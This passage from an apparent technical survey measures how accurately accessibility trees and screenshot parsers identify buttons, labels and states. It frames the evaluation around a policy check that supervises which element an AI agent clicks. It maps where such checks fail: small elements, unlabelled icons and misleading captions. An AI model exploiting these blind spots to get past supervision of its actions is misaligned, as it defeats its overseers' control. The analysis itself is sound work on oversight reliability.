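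These Android figures are more than five years old. *Caption* (2025), a paper on generating labels for image buttons, still cites audits from 2018 to 2022 as evidence of the problem.

Newer figures are available for the web. Each year WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker called WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites, examining each page's code after its scripts have run. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of detected errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* states that in 2026, 30.6% of pages had an empty button (one with no text describing its function) and 51% had a form field without a label.

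Most of the increase in errors comes from low-contrast text, which rose from 29.6 to 34 instances per page and accounts for 4.4 of the 5.1 additional errors. Low contrast makes text hard for people to see, but it isn't a labelling error, and a program can still read the text from the page's code. Empty buttons have slowly become more common since WebAIM (2019) found them on 25% of pages in its first audit. Unlabelled form fields affected 52.8% of pages that year, which is close to the current figure.

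The 30.6% figure is a share of pages rather than buttons, and a page counts as faulty even if it has only one empty button among dozens of good ones. *The WebAIM Million* (WebAIM, 2025) does give a per-element figure for form fields, finding that 34.2% lacked a proper label. The audit also covers only home pages, while the controls that matter most to a policy check, such as those for making a payment or deleting an account, are usually further inside a site.

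### The element under a click

A policy check needs only the element at the point of the click. Researchers in some early field studies of mouse pointing needed the same information, because they wanted to know the size and position of the targets people clicked in everyday work. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of these studies.

Chapuis and colleagues could extract the bounds of about 22% of possible targets through the accessibility interfaces of Mac OS X and of Linux with GTK, a toolkit for building interfaces. They had to use undocumented functions to find out how windows were stacked. Hurst and colleagues found 74% of on-screen targets through the Windows accessibility interface. Evans and Wobbrock reported 67% precision using the Windows automation interface, but precision doesn't account for missed targets, so this figure isn't comparable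 with the other two.

The operating systems and toolkits have changed since then, so these percentages can't predict how a current application would score. But one fault that Ben Akouche and colleagues describe is still relevant. An accessibility interface sometimes returns the container around an element, or the whole window, instead of the element itself. If this happened for the click at (560, 620), a check would receive the "Account" pane, which holds both "Save draft" and "Delete account". It could at least detect that a pane is not a button and ask the user.

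### Five kinds of fault

The published rates cover some faults much better than others. The table shows how each fault would change the entry for "Delete account" and which of the main audits would count that fault.

| Fault | Native entry for "Delete account" | Audits that would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent element | none | iPhone, macOS |
| Unnamed button | correct role and box, empty name | Android if the button is an image; web |
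| Wrong role | correct name and box, but listed as plain text | none |
| Shifted box | correct name and role, box in the wrong place | macOS; iPhone if the box no longer overlaps the button |
| Invisible element still listed | unchanged after another element has covered the button | possibly macOS |

A program can notice the first two faults and ask a person. The other three are harder to notice because the entry looks complete.

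Muryn and colleagues list wrong roles among the main faults on macOS but give no rate. The closest figure is for menus on the web, where page authors can use ARIA attributes to give custom elements a role, a name and a state. WebAIM's 2025 audit found ARIA menus on 4.5% of home pages, and 35% of those menus created barriers because they declared the role without the markup and interactions that a menu needs.

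Ben Akouche and colleagues warn that inconsistent scaling can make reported positions differ from actual ones. This can happen when the operating system enlarges everything on a high-resolution screen. For example, if the display is set to 150% and an application reports unscaled coordinates, the left edge of "Delete account" is reported at 340 instead of 510, and its top edge at 400 instead of 600. A check at (560, 620) would then miss the button, and might find another element whose misplaced box covers that point.

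Entries for invisible elements can raise an app's score. Zhang and colleagues started from the elements their annotators could see, so these entries never lowered a score. If such an entry's box surrounded a visible button with no entry of its own, the matching rule could pair the two and record the button as accessible.

Wrong names are the most serious fault for a policy check, and the audits provide the least data on them. Fok and colleagues tested whether an image had a label, but not whether the label was correct. WebAIM does check for obviously poor image descriptions, such as "image", a file name or a repeat of the adjacent text, and in 2025 it found them on 13.4% of the images that had alternative text. A "Delete account" button named "Continue" would pass both tests. None of the audits measures how often states are wrong either, such as when the accessibility tree lists a switch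 as off when it is on.

### Why developers leave gaps

*Unblind Your Apps* attributes most missing labels on Android to developers' lack of awareness and knowledge. Fok and colleagues found many apps whose developers had labelled some elements but not others, so this can't be the whole explanation. In March 2020, the FOX Now television app gained labels for "Home", "Live", "Search" and "My Account", while two other elements on the same screen remained unlabelled. The delivery app Postmates had a "Close" button with a label on one screen and the same button without one on another, probably because developers had copied the code. The developers of most of these apps seem to have lacked a routine for finding and fixing every missing label.

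Updates can also undo earlier labelling work. Amazon's Prime Video app had a button correctly labelled "Pause" in March 2020, but in May the button had no label, although its icon looked the same. The SHEIN shopping app began the study with 36 nameless elements, gained at least 21 labels in two later updates, and still had 43 nameless elements at the end. In about 82% of the monthly crawls, the app's version was different from the one in the previous crawl. A policy check that worked last month may therefore fail on the current version, even if the check hasn't changed.

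Other gaps come from the tools that developers use. Custom controls lack the automatic descriptions that standard ones get, and some programming languages make it harder to add descriptions by hand. Ben Akouche and colleagues describe support for the Windows accessibility interfaces in Java and Node.js as limited or complex. Old applications may have no active developer to add the missing descriptions.

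Games often expose almost nothing, because a game engine draws the whole interface itself. Some apps that display web pages in a component called a WebView have a similar problem when the WebView doesn't pass the page's elements to the accessibility tree. The audits largely omit these applications. Zhang and colleagues left out games, and Fok and colleagues excluded apps whose tree didn't expose most of their content, because their crawler needed the tree to navigate. Fok and colleagues expect their rates to be too low as a result.

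When a remote desktop sends only pixels, labels can be missing locally even if the application's developers labeled every control correctly. The accessibility tree containing "Save draft" and "Delete account" is on the remote computer, where the application runs. The local computer receives video of the window, and its own tree can describe the frame around the video but not the buttons in it. Unless the remote computer also sends its tree, a check running locally can use only the screenshot.

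## How accurately parsers find elements

If a parser draws no box around "Delete account", a policy check with only a screenshot has no element to match to a click at (560, 620). Ben Akouche and colleagues provide the most useful recent test of element detection. They built their detector, TargetFinder, to find every element on a desktop screen. It was made for pointing aids such as the Bubble Cursor, which selects the target nearest the pointer and so needs the position of every target. A policy check also needs every position, because the agent could click any element.

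### A test on desktop screens

The team annotated 520 screenshots, 130 each from Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the web. Together they contain 37,919 elements, with 8 to 252 per screen and an average of 73. Software suggested boxes and a person corrected them. Where an element's edge was unclear, the annotator tested the element on a live system when possible, for instance by hovering over it to see which area responded.

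The team trained TargetFinder on 468 of the screenshots and kept the other 52 for testing. In the scores below, a box is correct if its IoU with a real element is at least 0.5, whatever type the detector gave it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TargetFinder | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.885 |
| OmniParser (detector only) | 0.753 | 0.651 | 0.698 |
| REMAUI | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.455 |
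| UIED | 0.397 | 0.476 | 0.433 |
| MobileSAM | 0.348 | 0.167 | 0.226 |

UIED combines hand-written image processing with a neural network. MobileSAM is a general model that outlines everything visible in a picture, including many things that aren't interface elements. The REMAUI scores come from the team's reimplementation because the original is no longer available.

On a typical screen of 73 elements, TargetFinder's recall of 0.840 means that it finds about 61 and misses 12. Its precision is 93.6%, so about 4 of the roughly 65 boxes it reports are false. OmniParser's detector would miss about 25 elements and report about 16 false boxes. If an agent clicked 20 elements picked at random from such screens, TargetFinder would have missed about 3 of them and OmniParser about 7. Real clicks aren't random, but a check that asked a person about every unidentified element would still interrupt often.

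Human annotators also disagree with each other. Three more people annotated 15 of the images with the same instructions and tool, and their F1 against the original annotations averaged 0.933. If they missed as many elements as they added, that is about 5 of each on a screen of 73. That average is a practical ceiling for the test, because a detector that scores much higher is probably reproducing one annotator's habits. TargetFinder is within five points of it. The comparison is rough, since the 15 images may be easier than the 52 test images, and the tool's suggested boxes may have raised the agreement. In an earlier study by Evans and Wobbrock, three crowd workers labeled each target that someone had clicked, and they agreed only about 40% of the time.

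### How fair the comparison is

Ben Akouche and colleagues tested TargetFinder on their own data, which gives it an advantage over the others. They balanced the training and test sets by platform and element type, but they don't say whether they kept all screenshots of an application in the same set, as Zhang and colleagues did for the iPhone. TargetFinder may therefore have trained on other screenshots of the applications it was tested on.

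OmniParser's detector had no such help. It was trained on web pages, but three quarters of this collection comes from desktop systems. Ben Akouche and colleagues attribute its lower score to this mismatch and to errors in labels that nobody had checked by hand. Different definitions of an element probably also contributed. Their annotators marked paragraphs of text as elements, whereas OmniParser's detector was trained to find regions that users can click, so a paragraph it rightly ignored would count as a miss.

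The team also left out OmniParser's OCR step, because it added so many false boxes that the overall score fell. But the annotators had skipped most short, isolated words, so an OCR box around a plain caption counted as false even if the reading was perfect. People who run the whole of OmniParser get more boxes than the table implies, and some of the extra ones contain text that a check could use. (The team identifies the detector in OmniParser's newer release as YOLO11m, which agrees with PlusMinus1's reading of the weights.)

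The 19-point gap remains, but it measures how well each detector suits this particular collection. A company whose agents work mainly in a browser might find a much smaller gap.

F1 also doesn't measure how closely the correct boxes fit the real elements. Their average IoU was 0.872 for TargetFinder and 0.787 for OmniParser. If the whole error were a sideways shift, the 100-pixel-wide box for "Save draft" would be off by about 7 pixels with TargetFinder and 12 with OmniParser. The two buttons are 10 pixels apart, so OmniParser's box would just reach "Delete account". An error of this size hardly matters for a click near the middle of a button, but it could matter in a dense toolbar.

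### Small elements

Most elements that TargetFinder misses are small. Before detection, it shrinks the screenshot to fit within 640 × 640 pixels. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, this reduces the "Delete account" button from 100 × 40 pixels to 25 × 10, and a 16-pixel close icon to 4 pixels across. The network then represents the image on increasingly coarse grids. On one of the deeper grids, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of the shrunken image, so an element 5.5 pixels across fills only a third of a cell in each direction, which leaves little to distinguish it from its surroundings.

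Ben Akouche and colleagues ranked elements by the shorter side of the box after shrinking. The median was about 9 pixels, so "Delete account" would be close to average. They then scored the detectors on the smaller elements alone:

| Elements included | TargetFinder precision | TargetFinder recall | OmniParser precision | OmniParser recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.651 |
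| Smallest 50% | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.588 | 0.478 |
| Smallest 30% | 0.805 | 0.603 | 0.392 | 0.390 |
| Smallest 10% | 0.691 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.214 |

On the 73-element screen, the smaller half is about 36 elements, and at a recall of 0.700 the detector misses 11 of them. If the test screens have the same mix of sizes as the whole collection, nearly all of TargetFinder's 12 misses are in that half. The detector finds nearly all large buttons on familiar screens but misses more than two thirds of the tiniest elements.

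Small elements can be important. Ticking a checkbox may grant a permission or accept a contract, yet in a set of macOS tasks assembled by Muryn and colleagues, the median checkbox covers about 800 square pixels, roughly a tenth of the area of a typical dropdown.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring rule. Ben Akouche and colleagues argue that how tightly people draw boxes barely affects precision, recall or F1. This is reasonable for large elements, but small ones have less room for error. If an annotator draws a tight box around a 16-pixel icon and the detector includes 4 pixels of padding on each side, the IoU is 256 ÷ 576 = 0.44. The test then records a missed element and a false box, although a click at the centre of the detector's box would hit the icon. A detector trained on boxes from page code, like OmniParser's, is more likely to include padding.

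The team found that extra training on screens full of small elements made almost no difference, and that larger networks helped but took longer. Shrinking the screenshot less was simple and very effective, because an element is twice as wide inside the network at 1,280 pixels as it is at 640. Cutting the screenshot into overlapping tiles also helped, but took longer than the team expected. When a delay of 200 milliseconds was acceptable, a slightly larger network with an input of 1,920 pixels did best in their measurements. A policy check could usually wait that long, so it need not be limited to the recall figures in the table. Raising the resolution isn't a complete fix, though, because OmniParser's detector already works at 1,280 pixels.

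Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on phones. They shrank every screenshot to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, and their scores for reconstructing the tree fell on screens with more than 32 elements. They cite less accurate detection of small elements as a major reason. The average screen in the TargetFinder collection has more than twice that many elements.

### Unfamiliar software

Old programs that nobody maintains are among those that most need a parser. To test TargetFinder on them, Ben Akouche and colleagues annotated 71 screenshots of older software in various themes and resolutions. Precision fell to 0.724, recall to 0.669 and F1 to 0.695. At those rates, on a screen of 73 elements, TargetFinder would miss about 24 and draw about 19 false boxes, compared with 12 and 4 on modern screens.

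An F1 of 0.695 is almost exactly what OmniParser's detector scored on the modern screens, which were unfamiliar to it. The match may be a coincidence because the two figures come from different screenshots, but it suggests that much of TargetFinder's lead comes from having trained on similar software.

The detector did worse on phone screenshots, although the team had thought that training on complicated desktop screens might prepare it for simpler mobile ones. On 100 Android and iPhone screenshots from VINS, an existing collection of mobile interfaces, its F1 dropped to 0.319. About seven in ten of the boxes it reported were false, and it missed about two thirds of the real elements. Different annotation rules may account for some of this large drop, but probably not most of it. A detector that other researchers had trained on 40,000 Android screenshots also did poorly on desktops.

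Even transferring a detector from one desktop system to another is difficult. The team trained separate detectors for Windows, Ubuntu and macOS, using 104 screenshots for each, and tested every detector on all three systems. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Windows | Tested on Ubuntu | Tested on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.716 | 0.618 | 0.753 |
| Ubuntu | 0.410 | 0.828 | 0.657 |
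| macOS | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

The detector trained on Ubuntu found only 36% of the elements on Windows. The one trained on Windows did better on macOS than on Windows, which suggests that the Windows screens were harder or more varied. The macOS detector scored 0.943 on macOS, higher than the agreement between human annotators. Ben Akouche and colleagues suggest that their macOS screenshots are less diverse, in which case the test closely resembled the training data. Each system's test set had only 13 screenshots, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but the drops for Windows are too large to dismiss.

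Given these results, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide for choosing a parser. An organisation that wants to supervise agents in an old accounting package would need to annotate some screens from that package and run its own test. This need not be a huge job, since TargetFinder's entire training set has fewer than 500 screenshots.

### Element types and the tree

The scores so far ignore whether the detector gave each element the right type. When Ben Akouche and colleagues also required a correct match to one of their six types, TargetFinder's F1 fell from 0.885 to 0.723. They didn't try hard to improve this, because a pointing aid mostly needs positions. They note that pointing aids may need categories that don't match the usual types. One earlier design made "Save" easier to hit and "Don't save" harder, so it would need to sort buttons by how much harm a mistaken click would do. A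 policy check would similarly need to distinguish "Save draft" from "Delete account", although both are correctly labelled "button".

Muryn and colleagues report lower scores for Screen2AX on macOS. With five element types, precision was 49.1%, recall 43.4% and F1 43.8%. (The F1 is below the harmonic mean of the other two figures, probably because it is an average over types.) Without types, the detector located 65.4% of boxes correctly, so naming the type was a large part of the problem. Recall varied widely:

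- 57.5% for buttons
- 38.2% for links
- 24.1% for images
- 21.3% for disclosure triangles, the small arrows that open and close a section
- 16.2% for text areas, which include every kind of text field

In one application, the detector missed a set of red buttons at the bottom of the window, which Muryn and colleagues attributed to the rarity of such buttons in the training data. Designers often use red for destructive actions, so the "Delete account" button might well be red. Detection was also weak in Photoshop and the audio program Boom3D, which both look unlike standard macOS software.

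These figures are much lower than TargetFinder's 0.943 on macOS, but the two studies aren't comparable because they used different screens and element types. Screen2AX's reference boxes are also inconsistent, because they are native boxes that people corrected.

Muryn and colleagues also scored the finished tree, using a method from Wu and colleagues that breaks a tree into links between parents and children. The F1 was 77% for all links but only 31% for links attached to a leaf, an element at the end of a branch, such as a single button.

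Suppose the tree for a large window has 120 links, of which 80 join one group to another and 40 join a group to a control. A parser that reproduces all 80 group links but only 12 of the control links scores 77% on the whole tree (92 of 120) and 30% on the leaves (12 of 40). Both scores can therefore be correct if the parser recovers the outline of the window but loses or misplaces most of its controls.

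With a leaf score of 31%, the overall score can reach 77% only if nearly all the group links are correct and they outnumber the leaf links by about two to one. The Screen2AX collections average about 38 groups and 45 elements per screen, which would limit the overall score to about 63% even if every group link were correct. The parser's groups also overlapped the reference groups by only 55%. Either the test screens had unusually many nested groups, or Muryn and colleagues calculated the two scores differently, so the 77% is hard to interpret. The 31% is more relevant to a policy check because an agent clicks on controls rather than groups.

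Wu and colleagues found no such gap on phones. Their parser scored 0.60 for the whole tree and 0.67 for the leaves on iPhone screens, and 0.66 and 0.64 on Android. Box quality noticeably affected the tree. When they ran Screen Recognition's grouping rules on boxes from their own detector instead of the original one, the score on iPhone screens fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

### Older and newer benchmarks

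Screen Recognition set the earlier standard for phones. The mean average precision of 71.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported for iPhone screens in 2021 averages over large differences between types. Average precision was 87.5% for text and 79.7% for icons, but only 55.6% for sliders and 27.4% for ticked checkboxes, which the detector often took for icons. Weighting the types by how common they are raises the mean to 82.7%. (The paper's table prints 87.5% for this, but the individual scores and counts in it work out to 82.7%.)

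TargetFinder's comparable-looking figure of 89.9% ignores element types and comes from desktop screens, so it is not evidence of five years' progress. The older test is large and separates apps cleanly, which makes its result a more trustworthy forecast for unfamiliar software of the same kind.

Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026) built the newest large benchmark, *ScreenParse*, from 771,458 web screenshots with 21 million elements of 55 types. They also trained ScreenVLM, a small vision-language model that writes out the whole screen as a list of elements with positions and text. Their main measure, PageIoU, is the overlap between all the pixels covered by the predicted boxes and all the pixels covered by the reference boxes. ScreenVLM scored 0.592, against 0.294 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model about 25 times its size.

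A parser can score well on PageIoU without separating neighbouring elements. If it drew one box around both "Save draft" and "Delete account", the box would cover 210 × 40 = 8,400 square pixels, of which the buttons fill 8,000. PageIoU would be 0.95, but a check using that box couldn't identify which button was at (560, 620). The reference boxes also include containers such as cards and navigation bars, so a parser can get credit for the area of a whole panel without finding the buttons inside it.

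Stricter measures give much lower scores. After Gurbuz and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on their data, its PageIoU rose from 0.228 to 0.585, almost as high as ScreenVLM's. Its mean average precision, which requires separate boxes of the right type, rose from 0.023 to only 0.152, so the model was still far from producing a reliable list of elements.

Human annotation plays only a small part in this benchmark. The boxes come from page code, Qwen3-VL-8B assigned the final types, and a model rated the quality of each page's boxes so that the team could discard the worst. People checked samples to set the thresholds. The test pages are therefore ones whose code already described the screen fairly well, but a policy check needs a parser when the code doesn't.

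### Parsers and native trees on the same screens

These recall figures and the audits of native labels measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which source is better. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, found descriptions on 57.27% of the elements that needed one in a 2024 Android collection, but an element without a description can still have a correct bounding box in the accessibility tree.

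Their work does include a lookup much like the one a policy check performs. They searched the accessibility tree for the element at the coordinates of each recorded tap or long press, and found one 99.92% of the time. In 18.42% of the matched cases, however, neither that element nor anything containing it was marked as clickable. Without human annotation of the targets, there is no way to tell how many of the other matches were correct.

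Zhang and colleagues had human-drawn boxes, native elements and a detector's output for the same kind of iPhone screens, but they scored the native elements by a much more lenient rule than the detector's output. Their finding that 59% of screens had an element missing from the accessibility tree therefore can't be compared directly with the detector's scores.

Muryn and colleagues compared native accessibility trees with trees reconstructed by Screen2AX on the same 166 macOS screens, but only by measuring an agent's performance. GPT-4 received a list of elements and had to choose the one that would carry out a command. It succeeded 16.9% of the time with the native tree and 33.7% with the Screen2AX tree. This is good evidence that the reconstructed tree was more useful to GPT-4 on those screens. It doesn't measure how accurately Screen2AX detects elements, because a failure could come from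 a missing box, a poor description or GPT-4's own choice.

None of these studies scores native boxes and a parser's boxes against the same human annotations by the same rule. This test would be straightforward to run on the TargetFinder screens if someone captured the accessibility tree along with each new screenshot. It should also count the elements that both sources miss, because each source's overall recall doesn't show whether the parser finds the elements that the tree lacks.

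## How accurate generated descriptions and states are

After a parser locates a button, it reads the label with OCR if the button has text, or generates a caption if the button has only an icon. In the macOS training data of Muryn and colleagues, three quarters of the buttons have text. The data average about 30 buttons per screen, so a typical screen has 7 or 8 that need a caption. Phone screens should have fewer, because mobile apps more often put text beside the icon. But in the tasks the team assembled to test agents, 55% of the elements were icons and only 20% were buttons, so counting only buttons may understate how much captions matter.

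### Buttons with text

Neither Muryn and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how often OCR misreads a button. In Screen2AX, Muryn and colleagues chose a tool based on Apple's text recognition and call its performance excellent, but the only result they show is an error, in which it read the Bluetooth icon as an asterisk. Zhang and colleagues found that OCR was better than their own detector at locating text, but this doesn't show how accurately it reads that text. They also discarded screens with a lot of non-English text, so their results may not hold for other languages.

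Text on a screen is sharp and evenly lit, so OCR should make few mistakes. Small ones are often harmless. If OCR returns "Delete acc0unt", a listener or a language model will probably still interpret it correctly, but a rule that requires the exact phrase won't match.

Reading a button's label correctly isn't always enough to tell what the button does. A "Yes" button might delete an account or harmlessly keep a draft, depending on the question above it. The parser therefore has to supply the question as well as the label, and the program that uses them has to connect the two.

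### Icons without text

To test Screen2AX's captioning model, Muryn and colleagues collected 988 macOS icons and had GPT-4 write a reference caption for each. GPT-4 then judged whether each generated caption described a button with the same function as the reference. It judged 76% of Screen2AX's captions correct, against 44% for OmniParser V2's captioner. The gap was similar on CIDEr, a score based on the words and phrases two captions share, with more weight given to rare ones (0.68 against 0.39).

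The 76% is how often GPT-4 judged the model's caption to match a reference caption that GPT-4 had also written. Muryn and colleagues don't mention anyone checking the references against the applications. Suppose that 10 of every 100 references were wrong. If all 10 were among the 76 matches, only 66 captions would be correct. If none were, and the model had captioned those 10 icons correctly, 86 would be correct. Errors in GPT-4's judging would widen this range. According to the paper, GPT-4 also received the image when judging, but the published prompt contains only the two captions. Without the image, GPT-4 could not have detected a wrong reference.

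The difference between the two captioners' scores is more trustworthy than either score alone, because the same judge compared both sets of captions with the same references. The captions also seem to differ in meaning, not just wording. OmniParser V2's captioner described a bin as a "T" symbol, while Screen2AX produced "Option to delete a file or item". It described an arrow in a white circle as a push pin, while Screen2AX produced "Go to the previous page or step". Muryn and colleagues picked these examples to show their model's strengths, but a program using OmniParser V2's captions would be acting on badly wrong information about both icons.

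If these rates are accurate and detection and OCR are perfect, Screen2AX would wrongly describe about 2 of the 30 buttons on a typical macOS screen, and OmniParser V2's captioner about 4.

Screen2AX's errors are harder to notice. It captioned a share icon "go to home page" and a button for adding a marker to a map "go to next". These are navigation phrases, like the wrong captions for the data storage and table icons described earlier. The model may fall back on captions common for phone icons when it doesn't recognise a desktop icon. If so, its errors tend to make controls sound harmless, which could lead a policy check to allow actions it should block.

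### Generated labels and human labels

The human labels in these comparisons come from either developers or paid or volunteer annotators, and the choice affects the result. LabelDroid, the model from *Unblind Your Apps* (2020), was trained on developers' labels to caption icons. Widget Captioning, a dataset from the same year, has about 163,000 captions by annotators for 61,000 elements on Android screens. According to Haque's *Early Accessibility* (2025), the annotators saw a screenshot and a few sentences about the app from Google Play, but had no access to the app's internals.

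Developers often write little about what their buttons do. Muryn and colleagues reproduce the accessibility tree of a timer application. Four of its buttons have the descriptions "clock", "bar-chart-2", "user" and "book-open", which look like the names of icon files.

In *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what TalkBack, Android's screen reader, announces on 50 pages of ten widely used Chinese apps. Of 1,858 announcements, 28.8% contained no useful information because they were empty, generic, duplicated or made up of meaningless characters. The team then built SeeR, a screen reader that groups related elements and uses a language model to rewrite unclear labels. With SeeR, the share fell to 5.1%.

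Those percentages reflect whether annotators found an announcement informative, not whether it was accurate, so "go to home page" on a share icon could pass. SeeR also filters out and merges elements, which removes some poor announcements without improving any label. It works from the accessibility tree rather than the screenshot, so it can't name an element that the tree lacks.

Models can also imitate developers' labels more easily when the labels are generic. Coala, a later model that uses an icon's picture and information from the app's code, scored 134 on CIDEr against developers' labels (scores can exceed 100 on the scale used here). When Haque retrained it and tested it on annotators' captions, it scored 66. Haque attributes the drop to the annotators' more varied and informative wording.

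Haque ran several models on the same 1,635 Android icons, using the annotators' captions as the reference. The table groups the models' CIDEr scores by how much of the screen each model saw.

| Model | Information from the app's code | Icon alone | Icon and its container | Whole screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelDroid | no | 59.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Pix2Struct | no | 46.4 | 73.7 | 89.5 |
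| PaliGemma | no | 101.3 | 123.5 | 127.1 |
| Coala | yes | 66.3 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | yes | 61.6 | 66.3 | not tested |
| AltIcon | yes | 138.3 | 136.5 | not tested |

Pix2Struct and PaliGemma are Google models further trained on the Widget Captioning data. AltIcon suggests labels to Android developers while they write an app. This version of it is GPT-4o further trained on 1,425 icons.

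The two Google models describe icons more accurately when they can see the surroundings. PaliGemma gained 26 points from seeing the whole screen instead of the icon alone, and 22 of those points came from the container around the icon. OmniParser and Screen2AX both caption the cropped icon, so they miss this context, although a slightly larger crop might provide most of the benefit.

The jump from GPT-4o to AltIcon is harder to interpret. CIDEr scores are higher when a caption uses the annotators' words, so the model may have learned their phrasing from the extra training as much as the meaning of icons. Haque therefore had four people, one of them an author of the study, rate captions for 50 icons from 1 to 5. The annotators' captions and AltIcon's both averaged 4.1, and PaliGemma's averaged 3.6.

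AltIcon tied with human annotators, but it also reads names from the app's code, so the result doesn't show that a model can match them from a screenshot alone. In a social network app, AltIcon captioned an icon "hide profile" with the help of the word "hide" in the icon's code. PaliGemma, which had only the pixels, captioned it "start something". PaliGemma also captioned the backspace key in a mathematics app "go back", where the annotators had written "delete". Its score of 3.6 better indicates what a screen parser could achieve, at least with a model of that size and age.

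The annotators' captions are also an unreliable reference for scoring. For an icon named "privacy_icon" in the app's code, one annotator wrote "refresh button", another wrote "share post", and PaliGemma generated "delete". Haque reviewed 50 of AltIcon's lowest-scoring captions and found that 10 were valid descriptions that used different words from the annotators', and 7 were for icons so vague that the annotators disagreed. Misleading information from the code accounted for another 16, and too literal a reading of the picture accounted for 11.

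### Looking at the next screen

Sometimes the current screen doesn't contain enough information to label a button correctly. *Caption* describes a system that clicks the button, captures the screen that opens, and gives information about both screens to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven raters compared the system's labels with the alternatives for 402 image buttons from three collections of Android screens.

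For the 134 buttons with human labels from Widget Captioning, raters preferred the system's label 52.2% of the time and the human one 25.7%. The gap was much narrower against labels from a language model that saw only the current screen, at 39.5% to 34.3%. The next screen therefore seems to help a little on average, and most of the advantage over the annotators seems to come from the language model itself. The next screen probably helps more for buttons with generic or misleading symbols, the cases that motivated the design.

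This result is preliminary. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and the team excluded 43 of the 402 buttons after reviewing cases where a rater had chosen neither label. The team left tests with regular screen-reader users to future work.

The method also has to press a button to find out what it does. A policy check therefore can't run it on "Delete account" before deciding whether to allow the press, but a developer can run it safely in a test account and store the labels for later.

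Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The newer models probably write better captions from the same screenshot, but these studies don't measure how much better. Even a stronger model won't be able to tell apart two buttons with different functions if they look the same and have the same surroundings.

### On, off and selected

Of the three parsers in the earlier comparison, only Screen Recognition has a step for reading states, so the figures come from iPhone screens. Zhang and colleagues report average precision for each state of a toggle (an on-off switch) and a checkbox:

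| Control | Average precision | Number in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle, on | 90.5% | 131 |
| Toggle, off | 91.7% | 247 |
| Checkbox, ticked | 27.4% | 119 |
| Checkbox, unticked | 77.5% | 471 |

The parser gets credit in these scores only if it finds the control, recognises its type and chooses the right state, so 27.4% is not the share of ticks that it reads correctly. When the detector mistakes a ticked checkbox for an icon, the result has no state, but at least the box isn't labelled as unticked.

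Rarity can't fully explain the poor results for ticked boxes, since toggles are about as rare in the data and score far better. Zhang and colleagues blame the boxes' resemblance to icons, and suggest that a second model trained to tell the two apart could double recall for ticked boxes.

The "Public profile" switch from the earlier example would therefore be a fairly safe case. A ticked "Also delete my files" box above the "Delete account" button would be risky, because the parser might list the box as an icon, and the list a program reads wouldn't show that clicking "Delete account" would delete the files too.

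Using rules about colour and shape, the parser assigned the right states to tabs on 90.5% of the 936 screens where it detected them, and to segmented controls on 73.6% of the 337 screens where it detected those. Accuracy was probably lower for segmented controls because designers mark the active segment in so many ways.

Native states also have problems. Six of the ten blind and low-vision people Hu and colleagues interviewed described unreliable feedback about focus, selection or state in the apps they use. Neither team measured how often native states are wrong, so the two sources cannot be compared fairly.

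### Clickable icons

Screen Recognition predicts clickability only for icons. Screen-reader users told Zhang and colleagues that they could often tell from the words whether text or a picture was tappable, but that an icon's name gave them little indication.

The team chose a confidence threshold with 90% precision and 73.6% recall because wrongly announcing "button" misleads a listener more than omitting it. In an app with 100 clickable icons, the parser would mark about 74, miss 26, and wrongly mark about 8 icons that aren't clickable.

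Missing an icon is more harmful when the icon is in a group, because the screen reader provides no separate action for it and the user may be unable to reach it. Users told the team that faster navigation was worth this drawback. The threshold would work poorly for a policy check, because the 26 unmarked icons still respond when an agent clicks them.

### Studies with screen-reader users

Zhang and colleagues asked nine people with visual impairments to try Screen Recognition. All were regular users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, with an average of almost nine years' experience. Four were accessibility testers at Apple and five were volunteers. The researchers told participants to pick three apps that were difficult or impossible to use with VoiceOver, then spend ten minutes on each with ordinary VoiceOver and ten with Screen Recognition.

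Participants rated the apps' usability at an average of 2.08 with native labels and 3.73 with reconstructed ones, on a scale from 1 (not usable at all) to 5 (completely usable). The averages include a few apps that participants already knew to be accessible.

Chance probably doesn't explain such a consistent difference, but bias may have enlarged it. Participants always knew which version they were using and that the researchers had built the new one. They always used the native labels first, so they had just spent ten minutes in the app when they turned on Screen Recognition. The researchers defend the fixed order by saying that most participants had already used these apps with VoiceOver.

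Some of the reported changes are hard to attribute to politeness or practice. Participants discovered controls they hadn't known existed, including a slider in one app. One tester downloaded a game that exposed nothing to VoiceOver, turned on Screen Recognition and set a high score. These gains come from finding elements as well as naming them, so the rise in ratings doesn't measure caption quality alone.

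Participants sometimes had to interpret the captions. One icon was labeled "down arrow", which described its appearance but not its function, which was to move an item down a list. Two participants described problems of this kind and worked out what the controls did by experimenting. In a book app, Screen Recognition made the text readable for the first time, but the participant couldn't turn the page because that took a swipe from the edge of the screen, with no visible control for the parser to detect.

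Screen Recognition could improve little in apps that were already well labelled. Participants rated two apps 5 out of 5 with ordinary VoiceOver. With Screen Recognition, one kept its 5 and the other, a social media app, dropped to 4. Its developers had grouped each post so that VoiceOver read only the essential content, but Screen Recognition also read out the hashtags and the numbers of likes and reposts, which made browsing much slower. A parser detects these items on the screen but doesn't identify them as ones most listeners want to skip.

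Participants still found some uses for Screen Recognition in accessible apps. One enjoyed hearing descriptions of profile pictures and getting a sense of the layout. The person who gave the social media app a lower score valued being able to switch to Screen Recognition for details the developers had left out.

Six of the ten people Hu and colleagues interviewed use built-in or third-party recognition when the native output isn't good enough. One described switching on Screen Recognition when part of a page wasn't read correctly.

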